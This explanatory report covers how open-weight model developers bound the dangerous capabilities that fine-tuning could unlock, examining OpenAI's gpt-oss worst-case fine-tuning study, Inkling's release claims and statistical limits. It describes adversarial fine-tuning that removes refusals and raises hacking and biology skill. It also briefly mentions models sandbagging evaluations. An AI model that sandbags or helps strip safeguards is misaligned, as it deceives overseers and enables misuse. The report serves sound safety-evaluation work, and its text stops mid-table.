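# Stating conservative bounds on what fine-tuning can add to an open-weight model

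## What does a release claim have to bound?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, which takes most of the computing power and produces a *base model*. A base model continues text fluently but is poor at following instructions. The developer then trains it further on smaller, more selective data to turn it into an assistant, a coding tool or another product.

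Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. *Fine-tuning* here means any such training, from a short run on a few hundred examples to large-scale reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward) or another round of training on bulk text. A *recipe* is one complete way of fine-tuning and running a model. It includes the data, the training method and the compute, plus the tools and the number of attempts the model gets when someone uses it. Researchers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, often the percentage of tasks solved.

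A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw an update. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million monthly downloads and which nobody could have withdrawn. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users. But a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored, and the developer cannot make anyone adopt a corrected version (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

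The stakes of a release claim grow as open models catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

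### The attainable ceiling

The released model's own score is easy to measure, but a release claim has to bound what the model could do after fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that a developer should assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning.

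The *attainable ceiling* turns that idea into a quantity: the highest score on a named test that any recipe within stated limits could reach from the released weights. Write $w$ for the weights, $R(B,T)$ for the recipes that someone could carry out with budget $B$ within a period $T$ after release, and $s(r,w)$ for the score that recipe $r$ would give on average, with luck in the testing removed. Then

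$$C(B,T) = \max_{r \in R(B,T)} s(r,w).$$

The number in a release claim means little if any of its conditions is missing. The claim has to state the test's rules because scores depend on them. On its shorter hacking tasks, AISI allowed five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt, and a smaller allowance could have produced lower scores. The budget matters because somebody with unlimited money could train so long that the original weights no longer made any difference. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, set this limit for gpt-oss by assuming an adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. The period matters because methods improve. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release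 Risk Management*, lists financial capacity and time horizon among six attributes of an adversary that evaluators should fix before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial.

The budget in a release claim should be that of the best-resourced group that might plausibly share its work. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor, from ordinary users who never modify the weights to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. A separate ceiling for each tier would be unreliable, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards, improve it and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

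A developer can measure two lower bounds on the ceiling. The first is the released model's score. Leaving the model unchanged counts as a recipe, so the ceiling is at least this high, and it may be far higher. Sometimes the released model scores low because it refuses to answer, as when gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions. In other cases, light fine-tuning or longer reasoning reveals ability that default testing misses, which Casper and colleagues call a "capability overhang".

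The other score a developer can measure is that of its own best fine-tune. This is much better evidence, but it is still only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve. Tse and colleagues write that simulated attacks on the weights give "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. That may be true of what an outsider could get by prompting alone, but it is not true of the most that fine-tuning could achieve, since one team's best attempt cannot rule out a better one by another team. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger making the general point to Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

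To get from a floor to a safety claim, the developer has to add something. A *release bound* is a score $U$ that the developer states, with a given confidence, will not be exceeded under the stated conditions. At 95% confidence,

$$P\big(C(B,T) \le U\big) \ge 0.95.$$

The *margin* is the distance between $U$ and the developer's single best guess at the ceiling.

### Why a best guess is not enough

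Suppose a developer forecasts that outsiders will get its model to score 48 points on a test of dangerous skill, and it has decided in advance that 70 is the level of concern. Is a gap of 22 points large?

If a developer publishes a forecast of 48 without saying what kind of forecast it is, readers can't tell how often the ceiling will turn out higher. If 48 is the developer's median, the ceiling will be higher half the time. If 48 is an unbiased forecast, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the ceiling will also be higher about half the time, but only if errors in both directions are similar in size and frequency, which they may not be. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a volatile asset price whose median was less than half its mean, so the price would have exceeded an unbiased forecast on only about a third of days. Gneiting's broader complaint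 is that people ask for "a forecast" without asking whether they are getting a mean, a median or something else, and then judge it by a measure that may not match.

A ceiling of 49 would alarm nobody, so what matters is how far above 48 the ceiling is. Suppose two developers both publish 48, and their errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 8 and 15 points. For the first developer, the chance that the ceiling passes 70 is about 0.3%, and a 95% release bound is 61. For the second, the chance is about 7% and the bound is 73, which is over the 70-point line.

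Why use 95% at all, and not 50%? The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Say that every point by which the ceiling overshoots the stated number costs $a$, and every point by which it undershoots costs $b$. Let $F(U)$ be the probability that the ceiling lies below $U$. Nudging $U$ up by a small step adds a cost of $b$ if the ceiling was below it already, and saves $a$ if it was above. The best place to stop is where the two balance:

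$$b\,F(U) = a\,\big(1 - F(U)\big), \quad\text{so}\quad F(U) = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If an outcome above the published number is as bad as one the same distance below it, the developer may as well publish the median, 48. If it is 19 times as bad, the right number is the 95th percentile. Gneiting shows more generally that when the penalty for an error grows in proportion to its size, but at different rates above and below the stated number, the best single number to state is a quantile, meaning a value that the outcome stays below with a chosen probability.

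For open weights, there is good reason to think $a$ is much larger than $b$, because a developer that releases weights after stating too low a number cannot take them back. If the number is too high, the developer delays the release or starts with restricted access, and can still revise the number and release the weights after more testing.

The asymmetry has limits. Delay deprives researchers and cyber defenders of a useful model, and a model held back for a year may be obsolete by the time it is released. If equally capable models are already free to download, one more adds less harm, although Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases over successive releases can add up to a large one. Real harm also probably doesn't rise by the same amount with each point. How to weigh the harm of release against the harm of delay is a judgement, which a developer makes, explicitly or not, when it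 picks 95%.

### Four ways to be wrong

The spread of 8 or 15 points in the example comes from four sources of error: noise in the test, fine-tuning recipes that nobody tried, models unlike those used to make the prediction, and progress after release.

Test noise is the most familiar source of error. AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks. If a model would solve 48% of an endless supply of such tasks, and it tried 70 drawn at random once each, it would score between about 36% and 60% nineteen times in twenty. Using more tasks shrinks this error, which is usually the only one that the error bars on a benchmark chart cover. More tasks do not help with two related problems. A developer that runs twenty fine-tunes and reports the best score is partly reporting luck, which raises the score. Sandbagging lowers it. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed below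 their real ability during evaluation.

Untried recipes are harder to account for, because even a standard fine-tuning run involves choices of learning rate, number of steps, algorithm and data. Casper and colleagues judge an exhaustive search computationally prohibitive, and add that the choice of training data alone has a large effect on how well an attack works. Missing a recipe can only lead the developer to underestimate the ceiling. AISI similarly says that its own comparison probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

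A developer can also predict the ceiling from other models' results, but how well this works depends on how closely its new model resembles them. The closest published measure to the attainable ceiling comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they used thousands of fine-tuned models to estimate the score that 98% of models stay below at each level of pretraining compute. By the formula above, choosing 98% means treating an overshoot as 49 times as bad as an undershoot. They caution that the true boundary could lie above their estimate if some underrepresented kind of model or recipe does consistently better. The natural unit of evidence is the *model family*, a group of models that share pretraining data, architecture and developer. Models in a family tend to share prediction errors, so a hundred fine-tunes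 of one family provide far less evidence about the next family than a hundred independent results would.

Lastly, a release claim needs an end date, because the weights stay fixed after release while the methods for using them improve. Without an end date, the claim would have to cover every future improvement in fine-tuning, and nobody can honestly claim that. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and outsiders can apply many of these techniques to old weights. Zhang and colleagues checked for this drift by fitting their boundary on one period's models and testing it on the next period's. The boundary held up well on four of six benchmarks but kept rising on difficult mathematics problems.

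### A score is not a harm

Even if the developer gets all of this right and can defend a bound of 61, it has bounded only a test result. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. They cite a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

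The gap can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's simulated company networks have no active defenders, so a model that gets through one might fail against a well-guarded real network. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes safety testing as "an imperfect but essential proxy" for real capability in dangerous domains.

Capability is only part of risk. Tse and colleagues weigh it together with who might misuse the model, the setting in which they would use it, and how well society could absorb the damage. A score measures only capability, so in the invented example, the choice of 70 as the level of concern has to account for everything else. However careful the bound, somebody still has to argue that a model scoring 69 would be tolerable in the hands of anyone who wants it.

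## What have developers claimed so far?

OpenAI made an argument of this kind on 5 August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a determined attacker can train the refusals away and then train the model to be better at the dangerous task. So before the release, they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

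### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI judges danger by its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a "High" level for each area. For biology, High means the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out because they thought gpt-oss was not close to High there and that a little more fine-tuning would not change that.

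Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, but cannot train such a model from scratch. To play this role, the team used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Probably few outsiders had anything better in 2025. The team was much less thorough in varying its methods. It spent nearly all of its effort on one recipe class, further reinforcement learning on an almost finished version of the model, and looked only briefly at other methods for hacking.

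The team first made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. It compared them mainly with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge (what researchers learn by doing and rarely write down), but scored lower on three other biology tests. On another set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had given it extra training to address that weakness.

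The team tested hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. On the professional-level set, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its gain over the released model was small enough to be noise. On simulated networks, which required chaining many steps together, every model scored zero without hints.

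Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the hacking failures to general weaknesses. The model managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and gave up too early on promising approaches. This explains why training on hacking puzzles helped so little. Later improvement might come from better general skills, which developers everywhere are working on. By mid-2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 could get 11 steps into a 32-step attack on a different simulated network in tests by AISI. It is unknown whether later methods could bring gpt-oss close to that.

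The team also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open models that were already available and that it did not fine-tune. The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally performed best on biology, though its lead was often within noise. The paper concludes that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

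### What the 95% intervals cover

The paper reports 95% confidence intervals beside its scores. These describe only how much a score might have changed by chance if the same fine-tuned model had taken the same test again. A reader could easily misread them as describing how capable the model might become.

For hacking, the score is the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in 12 attempts. The team recorded 16 attempts at each challenge, according to OpenAI. A program then draws a new batch at random from the recorded attempts, allowing repeats, and computes the score again, a method called bootstrapping. After many such draws, the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the resulting scores.

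That range holds 90% of the resampled scores, not 95%. The error hardly matters here because a release bound depends only on the upper end, and 5% of the resampled scores lie above it.

A more awkward problem is that if the model failed a challenge in every recorded attempt, it also fails it in every resampled batch. Suppose the model has a 3% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. It will fail all 16 recorded attempts about 61% of the time. The calculation then gives the challenge no chance of being solved, although 12 fresh attempts would solve it about 31% of the time. Because resampling can drop a lucky success but can't add one that was never recorded, the interval tends to be too low, which is the wrong direction for a safety claim. Wallace and colleagues warn that their procedure can skew the intervals. It also keeps the same challenges in every draw, so the intervals leave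 out the uncertainty from which challenges the test happens to contain. For biology, the team says only that it bootstrapped the intervals.

Even a perfect interval of this sort would describe only $s(r,w)$, the score from one recipe, whereas the claim is about the maximum over all recipes within the budget. The paper's limitations section lists reasons the two could be far apart. The training data was small and missed some relevant skills, the tools around the model were basic, and further pretraining might add knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot. Each of these would put the maximum above the measured score without widening the interval. The interval also doesn't account for later methods, although the paper's conclusion has no end date.

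The study contains some evidence that the highest achievable performance was not far above its results. In hacking, the team tried supervised training on successful solutions, and also had the model choose among several candidate next steps. Neither added more than four points. In biology, the team tested indirectly whether more pretraining would help. OpenAI had cut some biology-related data from gpt-oss's pretraining by about half, but not from that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After both models received the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. If removing the data did little harm to gpt-oss's performance, an attacker might gain little by restoring it.

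That is reasonable evidence against easy gains within a few months, but weaker evidence about what a different team might do, because one group with one set of habits ran all of these experiments. Changing only the later stages of training can produce large gains. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that its Chinese developer credits the improvement to post-training. A year after the gpt-oss study, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still called it unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously when people can tamper with a model.

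### An extrapolation without an interval

In one place the paper does go beyond what the team measured. A patient attacker can let a model retry a hacking task until it succeeds. The team therefore asked how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges, and fitted this curve to its measured scores:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right).$$

Here pass@$k$ is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and $p$ is its chance of success on a single attempt. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent, and the chance that all $k$ fail is $(1-p)^k$. Real attempts are less varied than independent ones, because a model that has failed once will often fail again in the same way. With $\alpha$ below 1, extra attempts count for less. At $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones.

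The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. (The chart's caption gives the target as 50%, but the text and appendix both use 75%.) Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make this many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws. They expect that needing so many attempts would deter someone attacking a live system who wants to stay unnoticed.

Release documents rarely contain a forecast this explicit, and somebody could check it by running the model more times. But 367 is a point forecast, and the paper gives neither an interval for it nor the fitted values of $p$ and $\alpha$.

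A hypothetical example shows how wide the interval might be. Suppose the model solves 22% of the challenges within 12 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The curve then reaches 75% at 367 attempts, as in the paper. With the same score at 12 attempts, it would reach 75% at about 540 attempts if $\alpha$ were 0.45, and at about 270 if $\alpha$ were 0.55. A difference in $\alpha$ that would be hard to detect in a dozen attempts changes the number of attempts needed by a factor of two.

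Even a careful interval around $\alpha$ would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of formula. The curve must approach 100% eventually, which is correct only if no challenge is permanently beyond the model. If many are, 367 is too low, and the model might never reach 75%. If another team fine-tunes the model a little better, $p$ rises and 367 is too high. A safety claim has to account for the second possibility. Wallace and colleagues describe the estimate as naive.

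### What outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI asked for comments on its method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR marked six as urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and part of the sixth. As one of the changes, OpenAI corrected an early version of ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols, because it had overstated performance. OpenAI then ran all the models again.

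In the review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

OpenAI only partly met one urgent recommendation, a request for clear criteria for High. It first answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds fixed before testing. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

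This is a serious gap in the claim, because nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many points below the High threshold gpt-oss scored. Comparing it with o3 doesn't resolve this, because METR describes o3 as close to that threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored slightly below o3, except on one test where it scored slightly above.

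The assessment therefore relied heavily on ProtocolQA, whose human baseline is unclear. Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but OpenAI calls it the experts' consensus score and puts the median expert at 42%. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.

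The review also left out anyone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the weights for others to build on. Such a company may intend no harm, but developers should assume a budget like its own when they make claims about a release.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines, a start-up that also runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. The company says it tried to elicit worst-case capabilities by fine-tuning variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. It then ran these variants on its tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. It reports that the variants gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

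Removing refusals reveals what a model can already do, but in its study OpenAI also tried to teach gpt-oss new skills. How much this difference matters depends on the subject. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their improvement to removing refusals and to better use of tools, so removing refusals alone would have captured part of the gain. In hacking, gpt-oss had never refused, so OpenAI would have learned almost nothing from a variant without refusals. If Inkling also attempts most hacking tasks when asked, its "worst-case" variant may differ little from the released model on those tests.

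Thinking Machines publishes neither the scores of these variants nor any intervals. Ordinary benchmarks offer some indirect support for its conclusion. In Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling scores 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, against 82.7% for the open-weight GLM-5.2. A model that far behind on general computer work is unlikely to be well ahead on hacking. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, also tested Inkling's skills in the dangerous domains before release. Thinking Machines says that none of its outside testers found capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what open models already allowed. This evidence makes the conclusion believable, but it does not measure how much a determined team could add through fine-tuning.

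The company concluded that release was "not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". It does not say whether "not likely" means a chance of 30% or 1%, or how many points of extra hacking skill would be material. In the model card two weeks earlier, it had left out "likely" and stated that Inkling presented no risk of material uplift beyond what was already available.

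Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats that sentence almost word for word, although the two models pose somewhat different problems. When compressed, Inkling-Small can run on one high-end graphics processor, while Inkling needs at least four, and it scores slightly higher on one standard coding test (80.2% against 77.6%). A model that is cheaper to run is usually cheaper to fine-tune, so a fixed budget allows more attempts at finding a good recipe. Thinking Machines says it considered accessibility, and argues that people could already download models at least as strong. Its list of unanswered questions includes how uncertainty should affect release decisions.

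### Absolute and relative claims

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The first question leads to an absolute claim, which compares the model with a fixed level of danger. The second leads to a relative claim, which compares it with models people can already download. Thinking Machines' conclusion about Inkling is only relative.

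Write $C_{\text{new}}$ for the new model's attainable ceiling, $L$ for the level of concern, and $C_{\text{old}}$ for the highest ceiling among the models already available. An absolute claim has the form

$$C_{\text{new}} \le L,$$

and a relative claim has the form

$$C_{\text{new}} \le C_{\text{old}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest increase that the developer regards as immaterial.

A sensible argument for relative claims is that one more model adds little risk if equally capable ones are already free to download. Tse and colleagues would therefore test open releases most intensively when they exceed the best closed models, and more lightly when they are well below them. A developer making a relative claim also doesn't have to say what test score would indicate catastrophic risk.

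Relative claims can have a statistical advantage too. Many of the things that would make a forecast of $C_{\text{new}}$ too low would also make a forecast of $C_{\text{old}}$ too low. If someone discovers a better fine-tuning method next year, it will probably work on both models. Suppose the errors in both forecasts follow bell curves with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, and have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the difference between the two ceilings then has standard deviation

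$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\sigma = 15$, an absolute claim at 95% confidence needs a margin of about 25 points. A relative claim needs about 16 points if the correlation is 0.8, about 25 if it is 0.5, and more if it is lower. The correlation is likely to be low when the new model has an unusual architecture or unusual training data, since a method that works well on it may do little for the other models.

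In practice nobody knows $C_{\text{old}}$, because nobody has pushed the older models to their limits either. Wallace and colleagues cautiously fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, which made it look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. If a model does not stand out even then, the relative claim is fairly safe at the time of release.

The choice of baseline is harder to settle. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking as of June, completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 was therefore a clear advance on what criminals could already download, but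 someone comparing it with the closed frontier could call the same result reassuring. The assessment gives 95% intervals for some results but reports no fine-tuning, so it too measures only a lower bound on the model's maximum capability.

The baseline also changes as new open models are released. When SecureBio tested gpt-oss, the best open model available for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. OpenAI reports that Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before it had finished its assessment and largely closed the gap. This made the claim relative to other open models easier to make, although gpt-oss's own abilities had not changed.

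Over several releases, this can defeat the purpose of having a level of concern. Suppose the best open model has a ceiling of 50, the level of concern is 70, and developers treat a four-point increase as immaterial. After five releases that each add four points, the best open model has a ceiling of 70, and every developer has truthfully reported adding nothing material. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also weigh absolute risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

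Closed models have already crossed OpenAI's High threshold. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in its new family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Open models were then only months behind on hacking. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of further safety work because of how well the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once an open model crosses the High threshold, a developer could release an equally dangerous model and still truthfully make the claim Thinking Machines made about Inkling.

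## Which kind of interval fits a release claim?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines released their models without stating a margin for what other people might achieve by fine-tuning. A developer could set a margin by looking at what happened to earlier models. Suppose it has records for 12 open-weight models, showing how many points the best later fine-tune added to each one's score on a hacking test. The increases, invented for this example, were 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17 and 21 points. They average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 6.

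The developer is about to release another model and needs to decide how large a rise to allow for. Statistics textbooks describe at least three upper limits for data like these. All three can be labelled "95%", but here they are 13.1, 21.2 and 26.4 points.

### Three limits from the same data

A *confidence limit* is a limit on an average. An endless supply of similar models would have some true average rise, which 12 models can only estimate. Write $\bar{x}$ for the average of the $n$ observed rises and $s$ for their standard deviation. If rises follow a bell curve, the 95% upper confidence limit is

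$$\bar{x} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 10 + 1.796 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 13.1.$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal distribution to account for $s$ also being an estimate. Four of the 12 models rose by more than 13.1 points, which is consistent with the limit because it applies only to the average.

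A *prediction limit* is a limit on the next case:

$$\bar{x} + t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}} = 10 + 1.796 \times 6 \times 1.041 \approx 21.2.$$

Under the square root, the $1$ accounts for the new model's own difference from the average. The $1/n$ accounts for uncertainty about the average, and it is the only term that shrinks with more data.

A *tolerance limit* is a limit on a stated share of all cases, with a stated confidence. Young (2017), in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package*, defines it using two probabilities. For a share of 95% and a confidence of 95%, the limit $U$ has to satisfy

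$$P\big(\text{at least 95\% of all cases lie below } U\big) = 0.95.$$

The outer probability is there because $U$ depends on which 12 models the developer happened to have. An unusually tame dozen would give a limit that is too low, and this should happen only one time in 20. For bell-curve data the limit is $\bar{x} + ks$, where

$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\;t_{n-1,\,0.95}\big(\sqrt{n}\,z_{0.95}\big).$$

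$z_{0.95} = 1.645$ is the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution, and $t_{n-1,\,0.95}(\cdot)$ is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t-distribution, which statistical software can calculate. Young lists factors of 2.911 for 10 cases and 2.396 for 20. For 12 cases the factor is 2.736, which gives a limit of 26.4.

| Upper limit | What it limits | With 12 past models | With 100 past models | Chance that the next model exceeds the 12-model limit |
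|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The average rise | 13.1 | 11.0 | 31% |
| Prediction | The next model's rise | 21.2 | 20.0 | 5% |
| Tolerance | The rises of 95% of models, with 95% confidence | 26.4 | 21.6 | 1.2% |

The 100-model column assumes the same average and standard deviation. As the number of models grows, the confidence limit approaches 10, while the prediction and tolerance limits both approach 19.9, which is the 95th percentile if the true average and standard deviation are 10 and 6.

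The error bars on a benchmark chart cover only the noise in one model's score, so they are none of these intervals. With enough tasks, that noise would almost vanish, but the spread between models would remain. A developer could therefore know one fine-tuned model's score almost exactly without knowing how high the next team will push the score.

All the limits here are one-sided, because a release bound has no lower end. Published intervals are usually two-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% limit. For the 12 models, the upper end of the two-sided prediction interval would be 23.7.

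### The average model and the next one

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem: they combine many trials of a treatment into an average effect, but a doctor wants to know what will happen in a new hospital. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that reporting only the average can badly mislead. They constructed an artificial set of 80 trials whose results varied wildly, but whose average and confidence interval were the same as those of eight trials with similar results. Anyone reading only those numbers would think the two sets of trials gave the same evidence.

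Their real example is 14 studies of how well people with eating disorders switch between tasks. On average, they did worse than healthy people by 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.53. The prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.01 to 0.74, so a new study could plausibly find a setting with no deficit, even though the interval for the average excludes zero. Relying on the interval for the average would be the same mistake in a release claim, where the danger is that a new result falls above the upper limit.

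Higgins and colleagues also separate real differences between studies from measurement error. Some of the spread in the 12 rises is luck in the testing, and the attainable ceiling leaves that luck out. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true rises and $SE$ the standard error of their average. Their interval, cut down to its upper end, is

$$\bar{x} + t_{n-2}\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}.$$

Suppose test noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. Then $\tau^2 = 36 - 16 = 20$ and $SE^2 = 36/12 = 3$, and the limit falls from 21.2 to 18.7. The formula is approximate, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes its use of $n-2$ degrees of freedom as an ad hoc way to allow for uncertainty in $\tau$. A developer that doesn't know how noisy its old tests were can skip subtracting the noise variance, which usually makes the bound too high.

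For a single release, the developer needs a prediction limit. A tolerance limit suits a margin that many models will share, such as one in an industry standard or a regulator's rule. Environmental regulators make the same distinction when they test soil against natural background levels. ITRC's *Appendix A Upper Limits Used to Estimate Background Threshold Values*, guidance from a coalition of American state regulators, warns that a 95% prediction limit is meant for one future comparison. People often reuse it for many, and some clean sites then exceed it by chance. The guidance recommends a tolerance limit when many comparisons are planned. If a regulator told 100 developers to use a margin of 21.2 points, it should expect the margin to be too small for around five of them, and easily more if fine-tuning happened to add unusually little to the 12 past models.

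### Why unequal costs call for a high limit

The unequal costs that favour a high quantile also help to choose between 21.2 and 26.4. As before, each point by which the ceiling $C$ exceeds the bound $U$ costs $a$, and each point by which it falls short costs $b$. The total cost is

$$\ell(U,C) = \begin{cases} a\,(C-U) & \text{if } C > U,\\ b\,(U-C) & \text{if } C \le U.\end{cases}$$

Statisticians call this the *pinball loss*. Its expected value is lowest at the quantile $a/(a+b)$, which is the 95th percentile when $a = 19$ and $b = 1$.

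The 12 raw numbers show the same trade-off. If the developer had added 17 points to every model's score, only one model would have exceeded its bound. Adding another point would have raised the penalty by 1 for each of the other 11 models and lowered it by 19 for the one that exceeded its bound. The total penalty would therefore have fallen with each added point up to 21, the largest rise on record.

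The next model may beat the record, though, so the developer also has to allow for doubt about the true average and spread. If the developer assumes the rises follow a bell curve and starts with no strong opinion about its centre or width, the standard Bayesian calculation gives a t-distribution for the next rise. The 95th percentile of that distribution is the prediction limit, 21.2. If each point of undershoot carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is about 54 when the developer adds the average of 10 points, 31 when it adds 13.1, 15 for 21.2 and 17 for 26.4. For one release, the tolerance limit would have the lowest expected penalty only if an overshoot were about 84 times as bad as an undershoot.

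A developer might well think it is that bad. The developer can then state a 98.8% prediction limit, which is the same 26.4 points and makes that judgement explicit.

### Scores near 0 and 100

Adding points to a release score can give a bound above 100%. For example, adding 21 points to a score of 85% gives 106%. The same gain in points also means different things at different scores, since a 10-point gain removes two thirds of a model's failures if it starts at 85%, but one fifth if it starts at 50%.

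The usual remedy is to work with *log-odds*. For a score of $p$ percent, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{100-p}.$$

In log-odds, a score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 95% becomes about 3. This scale has no top or bottom, so a bell curve fits it better. The developer calculates its limit in log-odds, then converts it back to a percentage, which can never pass 100%. The medical review *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea* calculated prediction intervals for percentages this way because most of its figures were below 20% or above 80%.

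Suppose the 12 models all started near 50%, where 10 points equal about 0.4 in log-odds, and their log-odds rose by an average of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.24. The 95% prediction limit is then a rise of 0.85 in log-odds. The table compares applying this limit with adding 21.2 points.

| Score at release | Bound from adding points | Bound from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
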